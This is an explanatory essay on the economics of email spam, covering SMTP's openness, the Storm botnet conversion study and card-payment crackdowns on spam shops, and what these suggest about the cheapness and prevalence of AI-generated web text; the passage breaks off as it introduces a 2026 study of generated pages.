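# Email spam and AI-generated text: what the economics of spam suggest for writing online

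## How email works and why sending it is nearly free

Spam is messages sent in bulk to people who have not consented to receive them. Most of it travels by email, and the Computer History Museum, in *What Happened on May 3rd*, put it at up to 90 percent of all email messages. Spam is so common largely because one more email costs its sender almost nothing, so a sender can profit even if nearly everyone who gets the message ignores or resents it.

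Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made writing take far less effort too. A person can now use one to produce a passable article, cover letter or product review in seconds. "Generated text" means any text that a language model wrote wholly or mainly, good or bad. Email is the obvious precedent for such a sudden drop in effort, and the details of how email works explain much of what happened to it.

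### One message, from server to server

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which Postel's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (1982), written at the University of Southern California, set out. The protocol is still in use. Its newest revision, also titled *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's technical standards. According to the announcement, the revision makes no intentional breaking changes.

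In Postel's example, Smith, who has an account on a computer called Alpha, writes to Jones, Green and Brown on a computer called Beta. Alpha's server connects to Beta's and identifies itself with the command HELO and its name. It then sends a MAIL command with Smith's address as the sender, followed by a RCPT command (for "recipient") for each person. Beta accepts Jones and Brown but refuses Green, who has no mailbox there. Alpha then sends the command DATA, followed by the text of the message, which ends with a line containing only a full stop. Beta replies with the code 250, meaning OK, and is then responsible for delivering the message.

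Alpha states where the message came from in three places: it gives its own name after HELO, Smith's address after MAIL, and Smith's name again in the "From:" line, which is part of the text after DATA and which Jones will eventually read. The 1982 procedure doesn't require Beta to check any of these, and they don't have to agree with each other, just as the return address on an envelope doesn't have to match the letterhead inside. Anyone who can connect to a mail server and type a few commands can therefore send Jones a message that appears to come from Smith or from Jones's bank.

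Klensin (2008), who edited a later version of the standard, called SMTP mail "inherently insecure" for this reason and noted that even fairly casual users could fool a naive recipient. He still thought efforts to stop people from entering other addresses were largely misguided, because honest senders do it too, as when an assistant writes on a manager's behalf or replies need to go to a different mailbox. Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, graded the reliability of each piece of information available to a receiving server. The HELO name and the MAIL address are "easily and often forged". The recipient's address is reliable, since even a spammer wants the message to arrive. The only other trustworthy item is the numerical network address of the connecting machine. Much of the later defence against spam grew from that address.

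Early email left the job of checking a sender's identity to the sender's own computer. In *Why is there (still) spam...?*, Haverty (2025) recalls the ARPANET, the US government research network that preceded the internet, for which he wrote one of the first mail servers. Computers were so expensive that administrators controlled access with accounts, passwords and quotas, and people needed authorization to use the network at all. Readers could believe the "From:" line because people had to log in to the computers they sent mail from. Later, computers became cheap and personal, and anyone could run one without an administrator, but mail still relied on the sender's computer to identify the sender.

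Some of the openness was also deliberate. Templeton (2003), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam*, writes that the people who built the mail system wanted it to be extremely cheap, to let anybody write to anybody, and to protect anonymous speech. He adds that these "are not bugs." But a system designed this way also lets any number of strangers write to you for free.

### Why early servers forwarded anyone's mail

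Smith's message went straight from Alpha to Beta, but in 1982 two computers often had no direct connection, so Postel counted relaying among the important features of SMTP. A relaying server accepts a message for a mailbox on another server, adds its own name to the return path, and then acts as the sender, passing the message to the next server. Any server could refuse to relay, but most did not. A server that forwards messages from anyone to anyone is called an open relay.

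Strauser (2005), in *History of SMTP*, explains why this was reasonable. The network consisted mostly of military installations, universities and corporate research laboratories, few enough that everyone involved could recognize everyone else. Connections were slow and often failed. If the direct route was down, a neighbour's server could carry the message part of the way, and the neighbour could expect the same favour in return. Nobody needed to keep track of these favours because no one was sending vastly more mail than anyone else.

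That arrangement depends on its members knowing each other. A stranger could hand a relay one message addressed to several thousand recipients, let the relay's owner pay for the traffic, and never forward anything in return. Once enough strangers did this, administrators closed the relays, after arguing about it for a long time.

### Who pays for a letter and who pays for an email

A firm that advertises by post, by contrast, pays for paper, printing and a stamp for every letter. The cost of sending one more message, or of producing one more page, is called the marginal cost, and postage alone keeps it well above zero for a letter. The firm therefore has to consider whether a letter to each address is likely to earn back the stamp. Recipients spend a moment throwing away each unwanted letter, but postage limits how many they get.

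An email sender has to write the message and pay for a connection, but neither the work nor the connection fee grows with the number of recipients. Each extra recipient adds one RCPT line. Postel's protocol even encourages a server to transmit the text only once for all recipients at the same destination, which saved capacity on slow lines and also made it easier to send mail to a long list.

Lindberg calculated the burden on the receiving end. Suppose someone sends a 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 people whose mailboxes are all at one internet provider. The provider has to store an unexpected 100 megabytes. A state-of-the-art disk in 1999 held 4 gigabytes, so forty such messages would fill it. If the provider's server accepts all the recipients at once, the sender transmits the text once plus 10,000 address lines of perhaps thirty characters each, or a little over 300 kilobytes in total.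 The provider therefore stores about three hundred times as much data as the sender transmits. Many recipients at the time also paid for their telephone connection by the minute, so downloading the advertisement cost them money.

Disks have become vastly cheaper since then, and few people now pay for internet access by the minute. But the time a person takes to look at a message and decide it is junk has not fallen in the same way.

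Economists call this kind of cost an externality, a cost that an activity puts on people who have no part in the transaction. Factory smoke is the textbook case. Spam puts such costs on the people who delete it, the providers that store it and the owners of the relays that carry it. Because spammers don't bear these costs, the costs give them no reason to send less. Spammers' own costs are so low that a tiny number of buyers can cover them.

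Letters and email are both push channels, in which the sender decides what arrives. A magazine's submissions inbox is another. The web is a pull channel, where nothing arrives until a reader asks for a page. A bad web page that nobody opens takes up no reader's time, and it does harm mainly when something, such as a search engine, shows it to people who were looking for something better. A bad email takes up a moment of its recipient's time whether or not they asked for it. Since post and email are both push channels, this distinction can't explain why email filled up with junk so much faster, but the difference in price can.

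### 1978 and 1994

The earliest known email spam is older than SMTP. On 3 May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then the leading maker of minicomputers, invited ARPANET users on the west coast of the United States to see the company's new machines. *First Spam* (Press, 2011) gives the number of recipients as 393. The addresses came from a printed directory, and someone had to type in each one. According to Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, Thuerk and a colleague, Carl Gartley, worked on the text for a few days, but the mail program accepted at most 320 addresses. The rest spilled into the body of the message, and the two had to send it again to the people it had missed.

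The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the ARPANET, declared the message "a flagrant violation" of the rule that the network was for official business, and complained to Thuerk's boss. A user at the University of Utah reported that the message had shut down his computer, whose disk was nearly full. Richard Stallman, who later became famous as an advocate of free software, wrote that he couldn't imagine minding such a message. He took this back after someone forwarded him a copy, which began with pages of addresses. Mark Crispin, at Stanford, could picture junk mail on other networks with no way to prevent it. He guessed that the ultimate solution was the command that deletes an unwanted message, which leaves the work to the recipient.

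On the ARPANET itself the scolding worked. Templeton credits the network's well-known usage policy with keeping significant spam away for many years.

On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two Phoenix lawyers, advertised their help with the US "green card" lottery on Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups. They had hired a programmer to write a script that posted the advertisement separately to each group, although Usenet had a way to share one copy among several groups. Techdirt, a technology news site, puts the number of groups at 5,500, while the *New York Times* report reproduced in *30th anniversary of spam?* (Greenspun, 2024) puts it at more than 9,000. According to the same report, Canter paid nothing beyond his $30 monthly connection fee, which works out to roughly half a cent per group on the lower count and a third of a cent on the higher. The programmer's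 fee would raise those averages, but adding one more group would still have cost almost nothing.

Usenet was between push and pull, because readers picked their groups but couldn't control what strangers posted there. In a quiet group, the lawyers' advertisement might be the only message of the day. Furious users jammed the couple's telephone and fax lines and overloaded their internet provider, which hurt plenty of bystanders. The couple lost every account connected with the affair but were still proud of it. Canter told the *Times* that many people had called him to ask how to do it, and he and Siegel later published a book on the subject. The network's operator could telephone Thuerk's boss, whereas Canter and Siegel had only a $30 account and got a good deal of free publicity.

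### Spam and slop

The name comes from a Monty Python sketch about a café that puts Spam, the tinned meat, in nearly everything, while a group of Vikings sings the word over everybody's conversation. Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* traces its use online to players of MUDs, early text-based multiplayer games, who applied it to people who flooded the game with junk. In March 1993 a faulty program posted 200 messages in a row to a Usenet group, and some readers who knew the term from MUDs called that spam too. The green card advertisement made the word popular, and it soon spread to email.

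Spam is harder to define than it seems. Brunton's history of the subject, *Spam*, describes how the researchers Cormack and Lynam defined it as unwanted email sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient. When they applied this definition to the internal email of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, they marked stock tips, betting pools and religious mailings as spam. They later suspected that these were ordinary messages among colleagues at a Texan firm where stocks, betting and religion were popular. The text alone cannot settle whether an email is spam, because the same stock tip could come from a stranger or a colleague.

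"Slop" is a much newer word with a similar use. Willison (2024), in *Spam, junk … slop?*, a software developer's blog post, argues that before "spam" was in general use, it wasn't clear to everyone that unwanted marketing messages were bad behaviour. He hoped "slop" would make it clear that publishing AI output without reviewing it is bad behaviour too. The word was in use by 2022, according to Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, and a poet and technologist who writes as "deepfates" popularized it in 2024. Willison used it narrowly, for text that someone generates mindlessly and thrusts on a person who never asked for it. Many people now use it for anything an AI system made, which loses a useful distinction. A generated manual that an engineer has checked line by line is not slop in Willison's sense, and the green card advertisement was spam even though people wrote every word of it.

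Scientific American compares slop with cheap print rather than with spam. Cheap presses gave Britain penny ballads and the hack writers of London's Grub Street. Much of this writing was rubbish, but Shakespeare drew on the cheap print and Samuel Johnson made his early living among the hacks. On this view, letting more people write produces a lot of bad text, some of which turns out to be worth keeping. This is a fair objection to the assumption that generated text must turn out like junk mail. The article also grants that slop now costs almost nothing to make, while other people spend attention on it and become less sure of what they see. Readers bear the burden of slop much as the provider did with Lindberg's full disk.

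The comparison with email also needs care because email made only the copies free. Somebody still had to write the original: Thuerk's one announcement took days, and Canter's script posted one advertisement thousands of times. A language model can write a different message for every recipient, so the cost of writing falls along with the cost of sending. A good deal of generated text also goes onto the web, where readers choose what to open, rather than into inboxes. If writing becomes as cheap as sending, online text may follow email towards filters and paid delivery. It is unclear whether readers, writers or the machines that increasingly read for people would pay for this.

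## How a spammer makes money from one sale in millions of messages

Anyone who advertises in bulk makes money if the average message earns more than it costs to send. The average message earns the conversion rate, meaning the share of messages that end in a sale, multiplied by the profit on each sale. If *r* is the conversion rate, *p* the profit per sale and *c* the cost per message, a campaign pays when

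*r* × *p* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *p* gives the break-even rate, *c* / *p*, which is the share of messages that must end in a sale for the sender to cover the cost of sending. The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as designing a shop's website, because they don't grow with the number of messages. The formula also works for a web page, with advertising income in place of sales.

A reasonable estimate of a spammer's profit per sale is $50. Illegal online pharmacies paid spammers a commission of 40 to 50 percent, and the average order was nearly $100 in a campaign that researchers measured in 2008. The table below applies the $50 to five ways of advertising. The postal prices are rough estimates from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), and the spam prices date from around 2011. The prices of $1 per telemarketing call and $2 per thousand views of a web display advertisement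 are round numbers for illustration.

| Way of advertising | Cost per million messages | Sales needed per million | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal mail | $250,000 to $1,000,000 | 5,000 to 20,000 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 |
| Telemarketing | $1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Display advertising | $2,000 | 40 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Spam sent by a paid spammer (retail) | $100 to $500 | 2 to 10 | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
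| Spam sent from a rented botnet | $33 | 0.66 | 1 in 1.5 million |

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Someone who rents one can send 1.5 million messages and break even on a single sale. A firm that mails a million letters at 25 cents each needs 5,000 buyers to break even. Kanich and colleagues quote a trade association figure of 2.15 percent for the average response to American direct mail. At that rate, a firm could cover the cost of even the most expensive letters in the table if nearly every response ended in a sale.

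### Twenty-eight sales

For years nobody outside the business knew how often people bought things from spam. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2003 that Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer", had sold a herbal stimulant at a rate that works out to one sale for every 2,800 messages. Some researchers guessed that one response in a million would be enough for a profit. Kanich and colleagues wanted to measure the rate, and wrote that "the best way to measure spam is to be a spammer." They found a way to advertise a shop by spam and count the customers without sending any spam themselves.

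The researchers used Storm, then a large botnet. A few master servers held the message templates, the lists of addresses and the links to advertise, and worker computers sent the mail. Proxies relayed orders from the master servers to the workers and passed back reports of which messages had got through. Storm's software automatically made a newly infected computer a proxy if outside machines could connect to it. The researchers therefore infected eight virtual machines of their own, made them reachable, and waited for workers to ask them for orders.

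As the orders passed through, the researchers' software replaced the spammers' links with links to a website the researchers had built. It also added a code to each pharmacy link so they could match each visit to the message that prompted it. Their site closely copied the pharmacy that Storm advertised and had a working shopping cart. The researchers counted each visitor who clicked "Checkout" as a sale. The visitor then got an error page, and the site never asked for a name or card number. The researchers argued that the experiment could only reduce harm, because Storm would have sent the same messages to the same people anyway, and those who clicked now reached a safe site.

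The researchers also had to tell customers from machines, because security companies run programs that follow the links in spam. Such programs came from only about a tenth of the internet addresses that visited the pharmacy, but they made 87 percent of the requests for its pages. After removing them, the researchers had these figures for 26 days in March and April 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
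|---|---|---|
| Messages the workers were told to send | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages that receiving mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | about 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | about 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | about 1 in 376 |

Many of the 82.7 million accepted messages went straight into spam folders. The researchers couldn't count them all, but they had added their own test accounts to Storm's address lists. In those accounts, fewer than one pharmacy message in 14,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. Many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective protection. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States. The ranking was much the same whatever the messages offered, so the researchers attributed it mainly to differences in filtering and in people's experience of spam.

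Twenty-eight sales from 347.6 million messages is one in 12.4 million. This is the figure to compare with the break-even rate, because a spammer pays to send every message, including the ones that bounce. Later accounts often give a rate of about one in 3 million. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, gets this rate by dividing the 82 million accepted messages by the 28 sales. That is a fair measure of how people respond to spam that reaches their mail provider.

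The count of 28 is small enough that repeating the experiment under identical conditions could easily produce 20 sales or 38 by chance. The researchers warned strongly against applying their rate to other campaigns, and they couldn't check that all 28 people would have paid.

The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88, and all but one were for "male-enhancement" products. A 50 percent commission would have been about $1,370. In 2008 the retail price of sending spam was a little under $80 per million messages, so a spammer who paid someone else to send this campaign would have spent over $25,000. The price would have had to be 20 times lower for the campaign to make a profit. Even at $33 per million, the botnet price in the table above, sending it would have cost about eight times the commission.

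Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues concluded that its operators were probably advertising for their own profit and paid nobody for delivery. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that tricked people into installing its software. Only the operators would have a reason to send these, and the postcards went to almost exactly the same mix of addresses as the pharmacy messages. If the operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, their main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers, however many messages they sent.

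The postcard emails did far better than the pill ads. In one postcard campaign, about one message in 265,000 led someone to run the program, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless one. The postcards were free, and each person who ran the real program would have given Storm another computer to send mail from.

The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of Storm's workers. Scaling up from that share, they estimated that the pharmacy campaign took in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on the days when it was active, which would come to roughly $3.5 million a year. Half of that would go to the pharmacy. The rest is a good income for a small team, though the estimate is based on 28 orders. It is also far below the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that one security expert attributed to Storm.

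### Why filters lead to more spam

Suppose an offer will find ten buyers if ten million copies reach inboxes, and those sales earn $500 in profit before the cost of sending, which is $4 per million messages. Without filters, the spammer spends $40. If filters stop 90 percent of messages, the spammer has to send 100 million to reach as many people, which costs $400 and still leaves $100. Recipients see as much spam as before, but mail servers handle ten times as much. If filters stop 95 percent, the spammer would need to send 200 million messages, and gives up because that would cost $800, more than the sales earn.

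As filters improve, a spammer sends more and more messages until the campaign is no longer profitable. This works only if a blocked message can be retried with some chance of success, which Storm's workers ensured by assembling a slightly different message for every address from templates and word lists. The pharmacy campaign sent 347.6 million messages to only about 214 million different addresses. Some spammers quit when filters improve, but those with the lowest costs send more. Kanich and colleagues list this growth in volume among the ways that spammers adapted to filters.

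The low margins also make spam vulnerable to small cost increases. Storm's pharmacy campaign took in $7.86 in orders for every million messages, or about $3.93 after the pharmacy's half. An extra cost of $4 per million messages, or 0.0004 cents each, would have used up all of that income. At the same rate, someone who sends thirty emails a day would pay about four cents a year. Charging postage for email is appealing for this reason, although a spammer who uses hijacked computers may leave their owners to pay it.

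### The banks behind the pills

A defender can also attack the other two terms in the break-even formula, the profit per sale and the chance that a visitor manages to buy. In *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by many of the same researchers, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the weakest point in the steps after a person clicks.

In one documented example, a botnet called Grum sent out an advertisement for Viagra on 27 October 2010. The link led to a web address registered in Russia nine days earlier. A computer in China translated that address into a location, and a machine in Brazil served the shop's pages. The page that took the card details came from Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, a packet of pills arrived from Chennai, India.

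By 2010 most spammers worked for affiliate programs, which supply the shop, take the payments, arrange for suppliers to ship the goods, and pay the spammer a commission of 30 to 50 percent for bringing in the customer. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and visited sites that accounted for over 98 percent of them. Among the shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, they identified 45 affiliate programs and shop brands. They then tried to buy from each of the major ones.

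Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 went far enough to show which bank received the money, and these payments went to only 13 banks. Three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods on offer, weighted by the amount of spam. That share assumes that all the shops in a program used the same bank, which held in the test purchases with two small exceptions.

Spammers could replace a web address or a host much more easily than a bank. A single Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised web addresses, but a spammer whose address was shut down could buy another for under a dollar from any of about 900 accredited companies, and could move a website to any of millions of hijacked computers. Few banks would knowingly accept such customers, and opening an account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain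 kinds of payment to the few banks serving spam shops. They thought researchers could update the list of those banks, with a modest number of test purchases, faster than the shops could open new accounts.

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and raised its fines. Around the same time, owners of brands such as Viagra began complaining to the card networks. A brand owner would buy something from a spam shop and use the card record to identify the shop's merchant account, through which it took card payments. The card network then told the shop's bank to act or face escalating fines. Krebs on Security (2012) translated a Russian forum message in which the manager of one pharmacy program said that fines of $25,000 for every web address selling brand-name drugs began "raining down on merchants" in November 2011.

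For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues attempted 676 orders from 40 programs over two years. With few exceptions, a shop's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. Shops also change accounts for ordinary reasons, so the researchers compared 48 accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that stopped working without one. After a complaint, 69 percent of the next purchases went through a different bank, compared with 45 percent when there was no complaint. But the share of cases where no later purchase succeeded was 21 percent after a complaint and 18 percent without one, a small difference. Most shops that drew complaints found another bank, but moving could be expensive because banks held back part of a risky customer's income as security, sometimes more than $1 million, and a shop that was thrown out would probably lose it.

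Pirated software was an exception. In November 2011 one large software company targeted every program selling its products, and did so again each time a program opened a new account. Within weeks a forum member wrote that all the programs had closed, and McCoy and colleagues found it much harder to buy anything. A Latvian bank that several of the programs used collapsed at about the same time, which makes the cause a little less certain, but the programs' own announcements blamed payment problems, and they struggled for months to find new banks. Two programs survived by dropping that company's products and continuing to sell other companies' software.

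The pharmacies held out longer because their trade was larger and more profitable. Some asked new customers for a copy of their driving licence to keep out test buyers, and one spammer complained that new customers cancelled as soon as they heard about this. Many told the banks that their sales were cosmetics or groceries. Before the new rules, about 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct code, but by mid-2012 around 70 percent carried a false one. Others tried Western Union, cash on delivery or Bitcoin. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who worked on all three studies, wrote in a comment on Krebs on Security that American customers wouldn't use these methods and that sales fell by a factor of ten. He put the programs' net income at only 10 to 20 percent of their sales, so they had little room to absorb fines. In the formula, the crackdown didn't change the cost of a message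 but reduced both the conversion rate and the profit per sale.

This method had a gap, because only trademark owners, not the people who received the spam, had standing to complain to Visa. A pharmacy that stopped selling Viagra and offered the same drug under its generic name, sildenafil, might escape even if it sent as much spam as before. Bridy (2015) points out in *Internet Payment Blockades*, a *Florida Law Review* article, that brand and copyright owners had failed to get a law that would make card companies enforce their rights. They got a voluntary agreement instead, with help from the White House.

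Sellers of counterfeits also found new ways to accept card payments. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, the abstract of a talk at a USENIX computing conference, describes intermediaries that sell card processing to shops whose own accounts keep getting shut down. According to the abstract, counterfeit shops now depend on these intermediaries to stay profitable. The intermediaries' fees presumably come out of the shops' profits, so account shutdowns still cost the sellers money even when they don't put the shops out of business.

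### A hundred dollars of cost for each dollar of income

Spammers struggled to earn a few dollars per million messages, and dealing with their spam cost everyone else much more. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that society loses $100 for every dollar a spammer makes, which they called the externality ratio. They estimated that this was three times the ratio for car theft, where the owner loses far more than the thief gains, and at least 100 times the ratio for pollution from driving.

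Most of the cost is people's time. The economists assumed that a person takes five seconds to deal with an unwanted message and that an hour is worth $25, which comes to about 3.5 cents per message. They put the cost of this time at $14 billion a year, which implies that about 400 billion spam messages a year, or 1.1 billion a day, were reaching people. Spammers were sending around 100 billion a day, so filters were letting through about one in a hundred. Equipment, software and staff to fight spam added roughly $6.5 billion, bringing the total to a little over $20 billion. Spammers and their shops took in about $200 million worldwide, which gives the ratio of 100 to 1.

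The economist Joshua Gans, who discussed the paper at a conference, tested these assumptions in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* He asked some people how long a spam message took them, and the answer was closer to one second, which reduces the cost in time to $2.8 billion. He also doubted the technology figure, which roughly equaled the yearly revenue of Symantec, a security company. Some of what businesses pay such companies is profit, which is not a loss to society as a whole. He also cited a figure closer to $300 million for spammers' income.

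If all of this is right, the ratio of spam's cost to spammers' income is much lower. With one second per message and the full technology cost, the total is $9.3 billion, which is 47 times an income of $200 million or 31 times an income of $300 million. The lower ratio is about the same as the one for car theft on Reiley and Rao's own figures. Leaving out the technology would bring the ratio down to about 9 to 1, but that goes too far, because the servers and the engineers' time are real costs.

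Other corrections push the ratio up. Reiley and Rao's summary gives the ratio per dollar of profit, but the $200 million is revenue, and the shops had to buy and ship the goods out of it. Accounts of the paper also differ on whose costs make up the $20 billion. Conversable Economist describes it as the cost to American firms and consumers, while a passage from the paper quoted in the New Statesman gives it as the worldwide total. If it covers only the United States, the ratio compares one country's costs with worldwide spam income, and the true figure would be higher. The ratio can't be fixed at exactly 100, but every version that counts both the time and the technology comes out at 30 or more.

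Another objection is that some people want the mail. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat honest commercial spam as ordinary advertising and argue that there is demand for receiving it. Storm's 28 customers presumably wanted what they tried to buy. But to offset a cost of $20 billion, buyers would have to gain about $100 in value beyond the price for each dollar they spent, or more than $30 using Gans's lower total. Some buyers of cheap medicine may have gained that much, but it is hard to believe that the average customer did.

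Gans mainly doubted whether spam is a failure that governments need to correct. Reiley and Rao had calculated that without any filtering people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year, though they acknowledged that most people would give up on email long before that. Gans took this to mean that the money goes toward keeping email open to strangers. He put the price at $8 billion to $20 billion a year, thought that those who benefit should pay it, and wondered whether limiting email to people you know might be a better bargain.

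## What generated text costs and how much of the web it fills

A web page breaks even when its views reach its cost divided by the advertising income per view. Until a few years ago, the cost was mostly the writer's fee. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 study by the marketing agency Graphite, puts that fee at "hundreds of dollars" per article. At a cost of $200 and advertising income of $2 per thousand views, a page needs 100,000 views to break even.

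### The price of a thousand words

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. They charge around five times as much for the tokens a model writes as for the tokens it reads. Bond, an investment firm, quotes OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so a 1,000-word page comes to about 1,333 tokens. The table below adds 500 tokens of instructions. The prices come from OpenAI's price list and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which announced one of the strongest models on public sale in late 2026.

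| Writer | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Cost of the page | Views needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.07 cents | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | 1.4 cents | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 5.7 cents | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 7.2 cents | 36 |
| A person | | $200 | 100,000 |

The $2 rate is an assumption, the same round number used in the earlier comparison of advertising methods. Advertising companies keep part of what advertisers pay, and if they keep half, every figure in the last column roughly doubles. Some models produce long working notes before they answer, and developers charge for those tokens too. Even if the notes were nine times as long as the page, GPT-6 Astra's page would cost under 70 cents.

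A publisher with thousands of pages doesn't need readers for every one. Suppose a successful page gets 10,000 views and earns $20, and the rest get no views. With GPT-6 Luna the publisher breaks even if one page in 28,000 succeeds, and with GPT-6 Astra if one in 280 does. With human writers at $200 a page, the publisher loses money even if every page succeeds. The break-even rate for the cheapest model is getting close to that of paid spam, where one sale in 100,000 messages could be enough.

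Checking the text now costs far more than producing it. If someone whose time is worth $25 an hour spends ten minutes reading a page before it goes up, the check costs $4.17. That is nearly 60 times the price of the most expensive page in the table and almost 6,000 times the price of the cheapest. A publisher who only wants to cut costs will therefore publish text that nobody has read, which is what Willison meant by slop.

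Prices are also falling quickly. GPT-5.6 Luna, the previous version of the cheapest model in the table, used to cost $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut these prices to $0.20 and $1.20, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. The page in the table would have cost 0.85 cents before the cut and 0.17 cents after it. GPT-6 Luna lowered that to 0.07 cents within the same year.

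Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the longer trend in prices for Epoch AI, a research group. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls by 66 percent a quarter when a level of performance is new, and about half as fast two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

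None of these tests measures the quality of prose, and Roodman and Bye ask readers not to treat their figures as exact. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the article, pointed out that investors are covering the losses of AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may come from a subsidy. If so, prices could rise again when that funding ends. But someone deciding whether to publish a page today would pay only the current price.

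Further price falls matter more for good text than for the cheapest text, where a drop from 0.07 cents to 0.005 cents would change nobody's plans. At Epoch AI's rate of decline, a page as good as Claude Fable 5.2 can write would go from 5.7 cents now to less than half a cent in a year.

### A different message for every recipient

Spammers spread the work of writing one offer over millions of recipients. A language model can write to each person separately, about their own job, town or latest blog post. The cost of doing this is easy to work out, and it is quite high for ordinary spam.

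A million emails of 150 words (200 tokens) each cost $150 to write with GPT-6 Luna, if the model is also given 500 tokens of instructions and notes about the recipient for each one. Sending a million messages from a rented botnet cost about $33 around 2011, so writing them would cost more than four times as much as sending them. At a profit of $50 per sale, the added cost raises the break-even rate from one sale in 1.5 million messages to one in about 270,000. Tailoring therefore pays only if it makes people at least five and a half times as likely to buy. Storm's pharmacy spam made one sale per 12.4 million messages, and its sales rate would have had to be about 45 times higher to break even with tailored emails.

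A pill seller therefore has little reason to generate tailored emails, at least this year. If the price of writing falls 13-fold in the next year, the $150 becomes about $12, which is less than the old cost of sending. A sender who expects to make more than $50 from each success doesn't have to wait. Even with GPT-6 Astra, writing a million tailored emails costs $15,000, which a $50 profit per sale would cover if one recipient in 3,300 bought something. Firms that advertise by post need at least one buyer in 200.

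The change is larger where people used to write each message by hand. Magazines have accepted stories by email for decades, and sending one was always free, but the number of submissions stayed manageable because each story took days to write. Cover letters and web articles were also limited by the time needed to write them. Writing was most of the marginal cost in these cases, and that cost has fallen from hours of work to a fraction of a cent.

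### Half of new articles

Graphite measured how many articles people publish this way, using a random sample of 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of public web pages. The articles had publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026, contained at least 100 words, and carried article markup, a hidden label that identifies a page as an article to search engines and other software. Graphite's own software also had to classify each one as an article or a listicle.

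Three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, then scored every article by looking for statistical differences between human and generated prose. For Pangram and Copyleaks, Graphite counted an article as generated if the detector attributed most of the text to AI. For GPTZero, it used the program's overall label and counted "mixed" articles as generated. It then averaged the three results.

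To test the detectors, Graphite ran them on the 15,700 articles in the sample from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when people still wrote nearly all articles. The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of these as AI-generated. Graphite also had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each write 2,000 articles on the same subjects as older human-written ones. On average, each detector missed fewer than 2 percent of these. The highest miss rate was 4.9 percent, for Copyleaks on Gemini's articles.

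A year after ChatGPT's launch, 35.9 percent of new articles were AI-generated, and after two years 48 percent were. The share then stopped growing, at 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9 percent in the last quarter, and 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. An earlier Graphite study of 65,000 pages found a similar plateau using a single detector, Surfer, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reported in 2025.

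The detectors' low error rates come from tests on articles taken straight from the models. Many publishers edit a generated draft or have a model rework a human one, and Graphite did not test how well the detectors identify such text. If publishers did more of this during 2025, the true share of generated articles could have kept rising while the measured share stayed flat. Axios notes that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl. Their articles are presumably written by people, so their absence would instead make the generated share look too high.

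Graphite guesses that companies stopped adding generated articles because they found that such articles do badly in search results. This may be right for firms with a reputation and a marketing budget. But the cheapest producers may have published more, as low-cost spammers did when filters improved, because a page costs them only 0.07 cents. Graphite's figures are shares of articles rather than counts, so they don't show which response was more common. If human and generated articles had both doubled in number, the generated share would still be 50 percent.

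### A quarter of all pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines what share of all web pages, old and new, contain generated or AI-edited text. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The sample covered every language and every kind of page with at least 500 characters of text, from university sites to a Swedish rabbit breeder's.

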